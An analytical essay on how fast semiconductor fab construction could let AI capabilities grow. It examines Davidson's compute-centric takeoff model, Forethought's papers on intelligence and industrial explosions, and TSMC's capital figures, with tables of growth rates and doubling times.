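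The indirect effect works through GDP. The model treats spending on chips as a share of world output, so chip spending grows faster when the economy does. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary, GDP growth rises from 3 to 7 per cent, which adds 4 percentage points to the growth of spending on the largest training run. If the same 4 points apply to chips in general, their growth rate rises from 22 to 26 per cent and their doubling time falls from 3.2 to 2.7 years.

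This effect becomes very large near the end of a takeoff. The summary lists the median doubling time of world output at several points before full automation. The table below adds any GDP growth above the ordinary 3 per cent to Davidson's 22 per cent, on the assumption that the 22 per cent already includes the ordinary growth.

| Time before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Implied growth rate of chip production | Implied doubling time of chip production |
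|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.4 years | 27% | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 48% | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 118% | 0.6 years |

These figures are rough. The medians come from different simulations, and Davidson thinks the GDP growth rates are too high because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. Even so, growth in chip production would pass his upper bound of 40 per cent about two years before full automation. Steady growth at 118 per cent with a two-year building time would need more than nine unfinished fabs for every one in operation. Davidson derived the 22 per cent from physical limits such as complicated supply chains and scarce skills, but in the model a richer economy can overcome those limits by spending more, without waiting for construction.

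There is a case for some effect of this kind, since an economy that doubles every few years would have more machines, materials and engineers to put into fabs, and AI could make the people who build fabs more productive. Davidson writes that even before it can do all cognitive tasks, AI could raise the output of existing fabs or speed up the construction of new ones. But he doesn't estimate by how much, and the calculation includes no robots that could replace construction crews. It divides work into cognitive tasks, which people or AI can do, and tasks that only machinery and equipment can do. Davidson guesses that without more of that machinery, even unlimited AI could raise world output only about sixfold.

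Profits don't affect the rate either. A company that could earn ten times the cost of a new fab would presumably try to build more fabs than one that could only just cover its costs, but in the model both situations lead to the same growth after wake-up, apart from the effect of GDP. Open Philanthropy's summary acknowledges that the model doesn't represent the incentives to invest and instead relies on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up.

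The model's lack of a limit on fab construction probably distorts the last year of takeoff less than the table suggests. At the median rates one year before full automation, software would improve about 32-fold over a year and chip quality about tenfold, while annual chip production would roughly triple. Limiting growth in chip production to 22 per cent would leave production about 2.6 times lower at the end of that year, and the effect on the stock of chips would be smaller.

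## How much the takeoff model's results depend on those numbers

The length of takeoff in Davidson's model depends much more on how hard AI is to develop and how fast software improves than on how fast the world builds fabs. If chip production grew at 10 or 40 per cent a year instead of 22, a takeoff of about three years would change by less than two months. The delay between designing a chip and selling it matters more, but mainly in the last year or two before full automation.

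### What moves the result most

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reaches his median of about three years in several steps, which give a rough ranking of the model's inputs. He calls the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute over a takeoff the effective FLOP gap. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, the gap is 4 OOMs.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
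|---|---|
| The gap divided by the speed of progress, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations, where the median gap is 3.3 OOMs | 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

Automation makes the largest difference, and very little of its effect comes from fabs, because the model doesn't direct AI labour towards building them. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls this a conservative assumption. In a simplified version of the model, once AI has automated about 25 per cent of cognitive tasks, it adds more to research than growing human investment does. For chip production, the threshold is about 45 per cent.

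The gap matters nearly as much. Reducing it from 4 to 3.3 OOMs saves about a year, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Differences in brain size and intelligence among people suggest a gap of about 2 OOMs. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. The gap could be larger still if full automation requires training AI on tasks that last months rather than seconds.

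If AI is easy to develop, the gap tends to be small, and the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts. A developer can then cross much of the gap by taking a larger share. Davidson attributes most of the simulated takeoffs of under a year to the small gap, this room to take a larger share of chips, and AI having already automated much of AI research, none of which requires a new fab.

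His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a similar picture, with progress during takeoff at about 1.3 OOMs a year: 0.8 from better algorithms, 0.3 from higher spending and 0.2 from cheaper compute. Growth of 22 per cent a year in chip production is only about 0.1 OOMs a year, or a third of the amount from higher spending. At 1.3 OOMs a year, crossing a 1-OOM gap takes about nine months and crossing an 8-OOM gap takes just over six years.

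The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives results for sets of aggressive and conservative inputs. In its medium scenario, takeoff lasts 0.4 years with aggressive inputs, 5 years with best guesses and 27 years with conservative ones. These runs change many inputs together, so they don't isolate the effect of fabs. But a 0.4-year takeoff would end long before any fab begun during it could produce wafers.

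### Chip production over a three-year takeoff

Over three years, chip production grows 1.35-fold at 10 per cent a year, 1.9-fold at 22 per cent and 3.3-fold at 40 per cent. Those increases are 0.13, 0.29 and 0.52 OOMs, or only 3, 7 and 13 per cent of a 4-OOM gap. The rest has to come from better software, better chips and devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run.

The lowest and highest growth rates differ by about 0.4 OOMs. A takeoff that crosses 4 OOMs in three years crosses 0.4 OOMs in about three and a half months.

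Even this overstates the effect, because training runs draw on the stock of chips, whose growth lags behind changes in annual production. Suppose chip production has grown at 22 per cent for a long time while chip quality improved at 23 per cent. If production growth then changes to either 10 or 40 per cent, total world compute three years later is only about 1.5 times larger at 40 per cent than at 10. At the same average pace, that difference amounts to about seven weeks.

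Fabs have more influence on when takeoff starts. Chip production speeds up at wake-up, when AI can automate 6 per cent of tasks, but takeoff begins at 20 per cent. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that going from about 1 to 20 per cent takes 2 OOMs in the central case, half as many as going from 20 to 100. Wake-up falls within those 2 OOMs. At the 0.7 OOMs a year that Davidson expects just after wake-up, chip production could grow faster or slower than assumed for almost three years before takeoff begins. Extra chips made in that period bring takeoff forward without necessarily shortening it. The 22 per cent therefore matters more for forecasting the date of full automation than for forecasting the length of takeoff.

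### When takeoff is slow or software stalls

Chip production has more time to make a difference in a slower takeoff. The next table divides the distance by the speed of progress, changing only the growth rate of chip production. The first row uses the speed in Davidson's slides, which includes help from AI. The other rows use his simpler calculation, which leaves out that help. In it, progress runs at 0.7 OOMs a year while the largest training run takes a growing share of the world's chips, and at 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards.

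| Case | 10% growth | 22% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-OOM gap, with help from AI | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2-OOM gap | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4-OOM gap | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 4-OOM gap, share of chips cannot rise | 11.5 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 4-OOM gap, software stops improving | 14.1 | 11.3 | 8.7 |

*Length of takeoff in years*

These figures come from simple division rather than runs of the full model. They don't account for fewer chips slowing research, so they probably understate the effect of fabs somewhat. Moving from 10 to 40 per cent saves about four months in the first row and more than five years in the last, where most of the increase in compute has to come from new chips and better chips.

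The fourth row could apply if takeoff starts late. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run could increase its share of the world's compute by 3 to 4 OOMs, but he expected only 1 to 2 OOMs of that increase to remain available by 2030. The table's ordinary 4-OOM case assumes that 1 OOM is left. Once developers have used that up, they have to wait for new chips or find better algorithms.

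Better software still has the larger effect in most of these cases. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He chose this value cautiously, because it assumes that software efficiency has been doubling every 2.5 years, whereas most measurements in particular fields give one to two years. If the true return were twice as high, the 7.5-year takeoff in the table would shrink to 5.6 years, compared with 6.3 if chip production grew at 40 per cent. Software's advantage would be larger once AI does much of the research, because developers could immediately use a better algorithm to run more AI researchers on their existing chips.

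A very large gap makes fabs only somewhat more important. With a gap of 8 OOMs, the same method gives 17.5 years at 22 per cent growth and about 20 at 10 per cent. At 40 per cent growth, chip spending would reach Davidson's limit of 10 per cent of world output in about seven years, compared with about 13 at 22 per cent. After that, building fabs faster helps only as far as the world economy itself grows.

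### The delay matters more than the growth rate

Davidson's values for the hardware adoption delay are zero, one and 2.5 years. The choice makes little difference while chips improve at a steady pace. If designs double in quality every three years, so do the chips on sale, however long the delay, and they stay behind the newest designs by a constant factor. A delay slows progress during takeoff only if research is accelerating, because the chips on sale were designed when research was slower.

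The acceleration in Davidson's simulations is steep. According to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 2.7 years five years before full automation, 1.2 years two years before and 0.3 years one year before. If chip designs follow that path, and keep doubling every 0.3 years to the end, the chips on sale improve by the following amounts over the last three years:

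| Delay | Improvement in chips on sale |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 OOMs |
| 1 year | 1.0 OOMs |
| 2.5 years | 0.5 OOMs |
| 5 years | 0.3 OOMs |

Davidson's range for the delay therefore makes a difference of about 1.4 OOMs, more than three times as much as his range for the growth of chip production. Software and chip designs together improve by about 2.5 OOMs in the final year, and at that pace a difference of 1.4 OOMs changes the length of takeoff by only about half a year.

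These figures are rough. If software follows its own medians in the same way, the total exceeds 4 orders of magnitude, so the acceleration is probably too steep. A longer delay would also slow the research. Even so, the delay deserves more attention than it gets in the model's documentation.

Delays longer than Davidson's conservative value would make little further difference. Raising the delay from one year to 2.5 removes about 0.5 OOMs, but raising it to five years removes only another 0.2. This is because the chips on sale already reflect almost none of the acceleration when the delay is 2.5 years.

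### Criticism of the model's chip supply

One reader who reviewed the model objected that it ignores the risk of war over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. He estimated that a Chinese invasion would set AI progress back by 20 months, the time another company would need to catch up with TSMC. Another reader replied that new American fabs would make this much less of a problem after about five years. Twenty months seems short compared with C.C. Wei's estimates of how long a new fab takes, unless a rival already had fabs running a process almost as good.

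The speeds in Davidson's slides allow a rough estimate of how much such a shock could matter. If the world made no new AI chips during takeoff, chip numbers and chip quality would both stop improving, which would remove about 0.3 of the 1.3 OOMs a year. A 3.5-OOM takeoff would then last 3.5 years instead of 2.7. This ten-month delay is surprisingly short for the loss of the whole industry, and it is probably an underestimate. It assumes that software research continues at full speed, although researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and that developers can keep increasing their share of existing chips.

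That last assumption is weak for another reason. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges as a weakness that the model does not explicitly separate compute used for AI from other compute. Many of the world's processors are in home computers and other machines that a developer couldn't easily combine for one training run. If the usable pool is smaller than the model's total, developers will reach their maximum share sooner, and growth in chip production will start to matter earlier.

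The reviewer also argued that automation will raise GDP by less than Davidson expects, which in the model would also slow growth in chip production. In the simplified version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, full automation adds about 50 percentage points a year to GDP growth, which would raise growth in chip production from 22 to 72 per cent. Halving the boost would lower chip production by only about 0.1 OOMs over a year, so the objection makes little difference to the takeoff estimate, though it would matter more for a forecast of the chip industry.

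Another critic pointed out that inputs the model treats as separate may move together in reality. This seems right for fabs, because a shortage of process engineers or lithography machines would both slow the expansion of chip production and lengthen the delay for new chips. Changing one input at a time therefore understates the range of results. On the estimates above, the number and quality of chips together contribute about 0.6 OOMs over the last three years if both inputs take their slow values, 1.3 with the central values and 2.4 with the fast ones.

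### After full automation

Fabs become more important once AI can do all cognitive tasks, because some of the faster ways to advance AI will have run out. By then the largest training runs may already use as much of the world's compute as they realistically can. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives reasons why it might then take longer to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. These include the time needed to build new fabs, the physical limits on improving chips and the need for compute to run software experiments. Davidson nevertheless guesses that the step to superintelligence would more likely than not take less than 12 months.

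A fab started after full automation would not be running within 12 months at anything like today's construction times. The guess therefore relies on software and on chips from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives a roughly 65 per cent probability to a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. His median guess is that this would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, enough to make each unit of compute about 300 times as productive.

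In the other 35 per cent of cases, progress would depend on more and better hardware much sooner. Davidson thinks AI research could also accelerate improvements in chip design, but that the time needed to print new chips would limit this at first. Even after a software-only singularity, further rapid growth would need new hardware once the gains from software had slowed.

The model is a poor guide to how fast that hardware could arrive. In the model, general technology improves at a rate unaffected by AI, so machinery and equipment take many decades to reach a doubling time of one year. Davidson considers this unrealistically slow. He expects billions of AI systems to need far less time to design robot factories that can collectively build copies of themselves within a year.

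## Forethought's three intelligence explosions and the years needed for new fabs

Davidson's takeoff model includes no robots that could build fabs. He, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill considered such robots in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities caused by AI improving AI. They argue that building more fabs is the slowest way for AI to improve AI, but also the most likely to produce growth that keeps speeding up.

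### Three loops and their time lags

In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work that makes each chip better. In the full version of the chip production loop, robots do everything from mining raw materials to building and running the fabs.

| Loop | Time lag | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room to increase effective compute |
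|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | About 13 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 OOMs on Earth |

The software lag is the time it takes to train a new model. For chip technology, Forethought notes that fabs can start printing a new design within weeks but need longer to make a useful number of chips. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so printing as many chips as already existed would take roughly a year.

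The paper gives much less evidence for the fab lag, saying only that new fabs take "years", with no source, range or probability distribution. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a companion note on the start of an explosion, repeats the word without adding detail. "Years" is consistent with C.C. Wei's figure of three to five years for building and ramping up a fab, but also with two years or ten.

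"Many months" is also too short for part of the chip technology loop. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that improvements to ASML's machines often require new fabs, and Forethought agreed.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip engineering, then chip production, which is also their order from shortest lag to longest. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and must test their ideas physically. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

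This order leads to three possible explosions. A software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Even if AI automated everything on the same day, developers could train 12 generations of models during a three-year fab project. A full-stack explosion would therefore probably come last, but it could still happen if the software explosion had stopped or never started.

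### Why more robots should mean faster growth

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains where the probabilities come from. It uses r, the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

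For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so it gives acceleration only about a 50 per cent chance. For chip technology, it estimates about 4 after several rough adjustments to past data.

For chip production, Forethought relies on a simple argument about robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r equals 1. More robots also make more chips, which can run more AI systems that work on improving robots. If robots improve at all as a result, output more than doubles and r rises above 1.

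The argument is sound only if everything the robots use doubles too. Twice as many robots with the same number of lithography machines would not print twice as many wafers. The claim is therefore about an automated industrial economy, including chipmaking. A reader similarly told Forethought that a full-stack explosion might look more like AI labour expanding the whole economy, since at least the energy supply would have to grow.

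Scarce natural resources could push r below 1. Suppose doubling the robots and factories raises output only 1.9-fold because miners have to work poorer ores. Then r is about 0.93, and the growth rate falls by 5 per cent with each doubling. Technology that made the economy about 5 per cent more productive per doubling would cancel this out. Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity, and that there is a lot of room for growth before the materials on Earth or in the solar system run out. The evidence is only partly reassuring because it comes from economies that took decades to double. An economy that doubled every year would need the same innovations many times faster, so the argument depends on AI research producing them that quickly.

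For a full-stack explosion, the same note adds up the r values of the three loops and estimates a chance of about 90 per cent that the total exceeds 1. If chip production has an r of 1, even a small contribution from software or chip technology brings the total above 1. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns cases where several loops are weak together. For example, if extra compute adds little to AI's intelligence, both better chips and more chips help less. The 90 per cent estimate excludes regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, which the note says lower the overall probability.

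### Where the five orders of magnitude come from

Energy limits how far chip production can grow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000-fold growth, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

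Five OOMs is about 17 doublings. If chip production doubled every year, roughly the pace Forethought later proposed for robots and factories, it would take 17 years to reach the limit on Earth. At the 22 per cent growth rate in Davidson's takeoff model, it would take more than 50 years. The limit affects how far a full-stack explosion could eventually go, but it would have almost no effect on the first decade.

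### How the fab lag affects the explosion

The value of r doesn't depend on how long a fab takes to build. If construction took ten years instead of one, a full-stack explosion could come later, but the 80 and 90 per cent estimates would stay the same because they concern whether progress eventually speeds up.

The simplest growth equations predict that whenever r is above 1, growth reaches infinity by a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that this can't happen if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a minimum amount of time, though growth can still be faster than exponential. He also thinks it plausible that each cycle would improve AI by a fixed proportion, in which case growth would settle at a constant rate once the cycles stopped getting shorter.

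The lag makes a large difference to how soon growth becomes fast. The delay equation shows how much more new capital an economy must start each year, relative to its existing capital, to cut its doubling time from two years to six months:

| Construction lag | Required increase |
|---|---|
| None | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 91-fold |
| 5 years | 724-fold |

If productivity keeps rising, growth eventually accelerates in every row of the table, which is all the 90 per cent estimate requires. But an economy with a five-year lag might take decades longer to reach that point than one with a one-year lag. The probability of acceleration is therefore a poor guide to whether a full-stack explosion would happen quickly enough to count as an explosion.

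In a companion note, Forethought says that automating chip production would probably bring the smallest initial speed-up of the three loops, compared with speculative estimates of 2- to 20-fold for software. One reason is that fabs take time to build. The other is that developers may already have been increasing their training compute very quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that growth would be hard to beat.

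### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Forethought sketches three ways the explosions could follow one another:

- In the gradual scenario, AI progress is slow at first and speeds up later, as better and more plentiful chips begin to feed back into AI research.
- In the bumpy scenario, software brings a limited early jump, and progress then slows until the chip loops get going.
- In the rapid scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute by 6 OOMs or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the lags in chip technology and chip production so much that those loops take over before software noticeably slows down.

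In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, highly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. Forethought says strategists have given these scenarios relatively little thought. Both easily allow for the usual delay in bringing new fabs online.

The rapid scenario works only if the software explosion first greatly shortens the time needed to build and ramp up new fabs. Six orders of magnitude is about two jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the resulting AI systems would be far more capable than those at the start. The paper doesn't estimate how much faster they could build a fab. If the software explosion lasts a year, new fabs can take over in time only if they take about a year or less to build and ramp up, at least two-thirds less than Wei estimates. Better chip designs made in existing fabs could fill some of the gap until new fabs are ready, which makes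 a rapid AI-technology explosion more plausible than a rapid full-stack one.

More recent work gives some support to the software half of this scenario. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper, which Davidson co-wrote, concentrates on software partly because hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

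Chan and colleagues also warn that the limited data available suggest a software explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. If they do, developers would need many more chips before software progress could take off. The software explosion that was supposed to shorten the fab lag in the rapid scenario would then itself depend on new fabs.

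### The machines that make the machines

Each loop contains steps of very different lengths. In chip production, Forethought contrasts the final assembly of a fab with the much longer process of making "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines". It argues that a loop can still move faster than its slowest step, because AI will automate the quick steps first and the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones. It also says that in many cases the slow steps contribute only a small part of total progress, and gives examples for software and chip technology but none for chip production.

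Chip production is the hardest case for the claim. A leading-edge fab can't open without lithography machines, whereas a developer can skip a slow line of software research and still benefit from the others. If robots assembled fabs in half the time but ASML's output grew no faster, some fabs would open sooner, but growth would then slow to the rate at which new lithography machines arrived. Getting more wafers out of each machine would help only to a limited extent.

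The delay equation suggests that Forethought is still partly right about steady growth. If an economy would double every year without delays, but builders must order 90 per cent of a fab, by cost, one year before it opens and the other 10 per cent six years before, the doubling time is about 2.0 years. It would be 1.6 years if everything had a one-year lag and 3.4 years if everything had a six-year lag. The slow step affects the doubling time more than its share of the cost suggests, but doesn't determine it alone.

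This result depends on builders knowing six years in advance how many fabs they will want. At the start of an explosion they wouldn't know. Apart from any spare capacity, the first large increase in chip production would have to wait for toolmakers to expand and then for new fabs to start producing. Forethought's claim is therefore reasonable for an expansion already under way but weak for the first few years.

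AI could shorten the chain by inventing simpler tools, but existing machines would have to build the first of them. Ord cites designing a successor to EUV lithography as a loop that takes decades. He also doubts that very short loops can keep improving AI for long if everything else stays the same, because each covers only a small part of the work. This is a reason not to rely on the quick steps to speed up the slow ones.

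### Could compute double in a day?

In an appendix, Forethought asks how fast AI progress could become in theory, and suggests that effective compute might double about once a day. It had recently been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold increase takes three years. With daily doublings, the same increase would take ten days, about 100 times faster.

The evidence for how fast chip production could grow comes from fruit flies. At 29°C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. On a simple calculation, two flies become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. Every fly has a brain, so biology can evidently copy a kind of computer that quickly.

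Forethought acknowledges that chips may be harder to copy than fly brains. Chips might take longer to make because they can run almost any software, whereas nobody can program a fly's brain that way. But evolution probably hasn't found the fastest way to copy brains, so machines designed for the purpose might double faster than flies do. The example therefore shows that a daily doubling is possible for one kind of computing, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the rate.

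The comparison with flies is very weak evidence about fabs. A fly population can double in less time than a fly takes to mature because each pair produces so many offspring. A chip industry that grew this way would need more than 50 unfinished fabs for every one in operation. Flies also eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a self-copying chip industry would have to refine its own silicon and build its own lithography machines. Even if the industry doubled every day, it would use up Forethought's 5 orders of magnitude of room for growth on Earth in less than three weeks. The paper presents the one-day doubling time as a theoretical possibility and notes that regulation or physical limits could prevent progress that fast.

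## Forethought's industrial explosion: a one-year doubling time for robots and factories

Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* two months after its paper on intelligence explosions. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough research note, suggest that in an automated economy, robots and the factories that make them could initially double in about a year. By comparison, the most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years. The estimate assumes today's physical technology, plus cheap and plentiful AI to run the machines. It covers factories in general, but chip fabs are among the slowest and most expensive to build.

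Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. Better workers might double physical output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast this loop would run, one from the value of factories and one from the price of a robot.

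### The estimate from factories

The factory estimate asks how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. If a $1 billion factory adds $500 million of value a year in the form of new machines and buildings, it needs two years to produce the equivalent of itself:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value added per year

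The note inverts this ratio in its summary table, which would mean that less productive factories double faster. Its worked examples use the correct version. It also lists American manufacturing as having $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, when both should be in trillions. Data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirm this. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts manufacturers' fixed assets at $5.46 trillion in 2022, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts value added at $2.67 trillion for the same year. The ratio of capital to value added is 2.05 years, so the errors don't affect the result.

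The two-year doubling time for American factories assumes that robots do all the work and that all output goes into expansion, whereas today's factories need human operators and mostly make things other than new capital. The calculation also ignores labour costs, which Forethought puts at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would do that work for less, but they would have to be built too. Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this cost. That may be true of ordinary factories, but fabs already run around the clock, so they would not get this gain.

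The $5.46 trillion covers only manufacturing, but an automated economy would also have to expand its mines and power stations. American mining alone had about $2 trillion of fixed assets in 2022, according to CEIC. On the other hand, the Bureau counts software and research as fixed assets, so manufacturers' buildings and machines are worth less than $5.46 trillion. Binder treats the missing sectors more carefully, with an estimate that covers the whole economy.

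Forethought then cuts the doubling time from two years to one or less because AI would manage the factories better than people do. The gains from better workers and better-run firms multiply to sixfold, but in a footnote about productivity, Forethought uses only two- to fourfold "given the difficulty of quickly making new factories", which is a rough allowance for construction time.

The sixfold figure is doubtful for fabs. Part of it comes from studies finding that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Where a machine sets the pace, as in lithography, a better operator can reduce errors and stoppages but can't make the machine print twice as many wafers.

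### Adding construction time

The note says that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but calls this a small factor because people can finish ambitious factories in under a year when they really try. Tesla's Shanghai car factory gives this some support, as it went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. Leading-edge fabs have all taken much longer.

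The simple ratio leaves out both construction time and compounding, and the two omissions partly cancel. If new capital started work immediately and helped to build more, American manufacturing capital would double in 1.4 years rather than 2.05. The delay equation can include both effects. In that equation, *a* is the yearly rate of new construction relative to existing capital, which is 0.49 when capital worth $5.46 trillion adds $2.67 trillion a year.

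| Output per unit of capital | No delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in US manufacturing in 2022 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Twice as high | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Four times as high | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Six times as high | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

*Doubling time in years, if all output goes into new capital and nothing wears out*

With the full sixfold gain and a delay of one to two years, capital doubles in 0.7 to 1.0 years, which agrees with Forethought's one-year figure, so the allowance in the footnote was about right for ordinary factories. Without any gain from AI management, the same delays give a doubling time of 2.0 to 2.5 years. The one-year figure depends more on how much AI improves the use of existing machines than on whether a factory takes one year or two to build.

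The four-year column is closer to the three to five years C.C. Wei gives for building and ramping up a fab. If capital takes four years to install, it doubles in a year and a half, even with the sixfold gain. This column is somewhat too pessimistic for steady growth, because builders spread their spending over the project. But it fits an economy in which fabs are a large part of what the robots have to build better than the one-year column does.

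### The estimate from robots

The robot estimate starts with an imaginary case in which humanoid robots that can do any physical job appear tomorrow at today's prices. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it would be twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost about $30,000 to $150,000, and the note uses $100,000:

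payback time = cost of a robot / value of its work per year = $100,000 / $240,000 ≈ 5 months

The note also has this ratio inverted. The result is sensitive to the robot's price, since a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks and a $150,000 robot in seven and a half months.

Forethought doesn't accept a five-month doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the manufacturer spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. If the robot population doubled every year, the manufacturer would need new factories much sooner, so the price of one year's robots would have to cover the full cost. Factory costs per robot would be ten times higher, or five times higher with a two-year doubling time.

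The effect depends on how much of the robot's price pays for the factory, which the note doesn't estimate. Robots earn enough to pay for their own doubling, including the factories, in about 1.1 years if that share is a fifth, 1.6 years if it is half, and 2.0 years if it is the whole price. Forethought's adjusted range of one to two years therefore covers almost any plausible share.

The other reason for the longer estimate is construction time. According to the note, a new factory takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robot population in five months would require builders to finish factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. Working at that speed would probably add very large costs, if it is possible at all.

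Under the delay equation, faster growth doesn't require factories that can be built in weeks. An economy can double in five months while each factory takes 18 months to build, but its capital has to be about 12 times as productive as it would need to be with no delay. It would also have 11 units of capital under construction for every unit in operation. If builders cut construction to five months, capital would only have to be twice as productive as with no delay. A five-month doubling time still looks out of reach at the start, because the 12-fold requirement for 18-month construction is double the largest gain that Forethought considers.

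Forethought then shortens the range again. If half the cost of a robot today pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management, free AI labour would halve the robot's cost. Forethought estimates that this would halve the doubling time to about a year or less. That is slightly too optimistic, because robots that double faster also need more factories per year. With factory costs included, halving every cost cuts a doubling time of 2.0 years to 1.4, and one of 1.1 years to 0.7. The estimate of about a year still holds, but the case for "or less" is weaker.

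Davidson and Hadshar give the robot estimate less weight than the factory estimate. They also expect the real transition to be easier than the imaginary one, since human workers would help and manufacturers could convert existing plants before building new ones. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was strong. But the appendix puts the initial doubling time at "a few years, rather than months or decades", while the main text says it is on the order of a year. Over six years, capital would grow 64-fold if it doubled every year but only fourfold if it doubled every three years.

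### The factory estimate applied to TSMC

The factory method can also be applied to a chipmaker. TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) lists property, plant and equipment worth $135 billion at the end of June 2026. In the first half of the year, TSMC had an operating income of $45.1 billion and charged $11.5 billion for depreciation and amortisation, the gradual writing-off of its assets. Doubling the sum of these to cover a full year gives $113 billion, TSMC's value added excluding wages. Dividing the $135 billion by this figure gives about 1.2 years, and including wages would make the result shorter.

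TSMC therefore appears to reproduce its capital nearly twice as fast as American manufacturing, although its factories are far harder to build. The main reason is the high price of chips. AI companies are competing for a limited supply of wafers, and TSMC kept 67 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the first half of 2026, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. If customers paid a third less for wafers, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 years, even though the fabs would produce the same output.

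The change from 2024 to 2025 shows how misleading the ratio of capital to operating income can be. According to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), operating income rose by 46 per cent in 2025 but wafer shipments by only 16 per cent. TSMC reported a 14 per cent rise in the value of its property, plant and equipment over the same year, so wafer output grew about as fast as the capital that produced it. Yet the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.9 years, as if the fabs had become much more productive. Some of the extra income came from more advanced wafers, which hold better chips, rather than from higher prices for the same product.

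The gap has probably widened since. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter operating income was 75 per cent higher than a year earlier. Profits rose that fast even though growing shipments of 2-nanometer chips lowered the gross margin from the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

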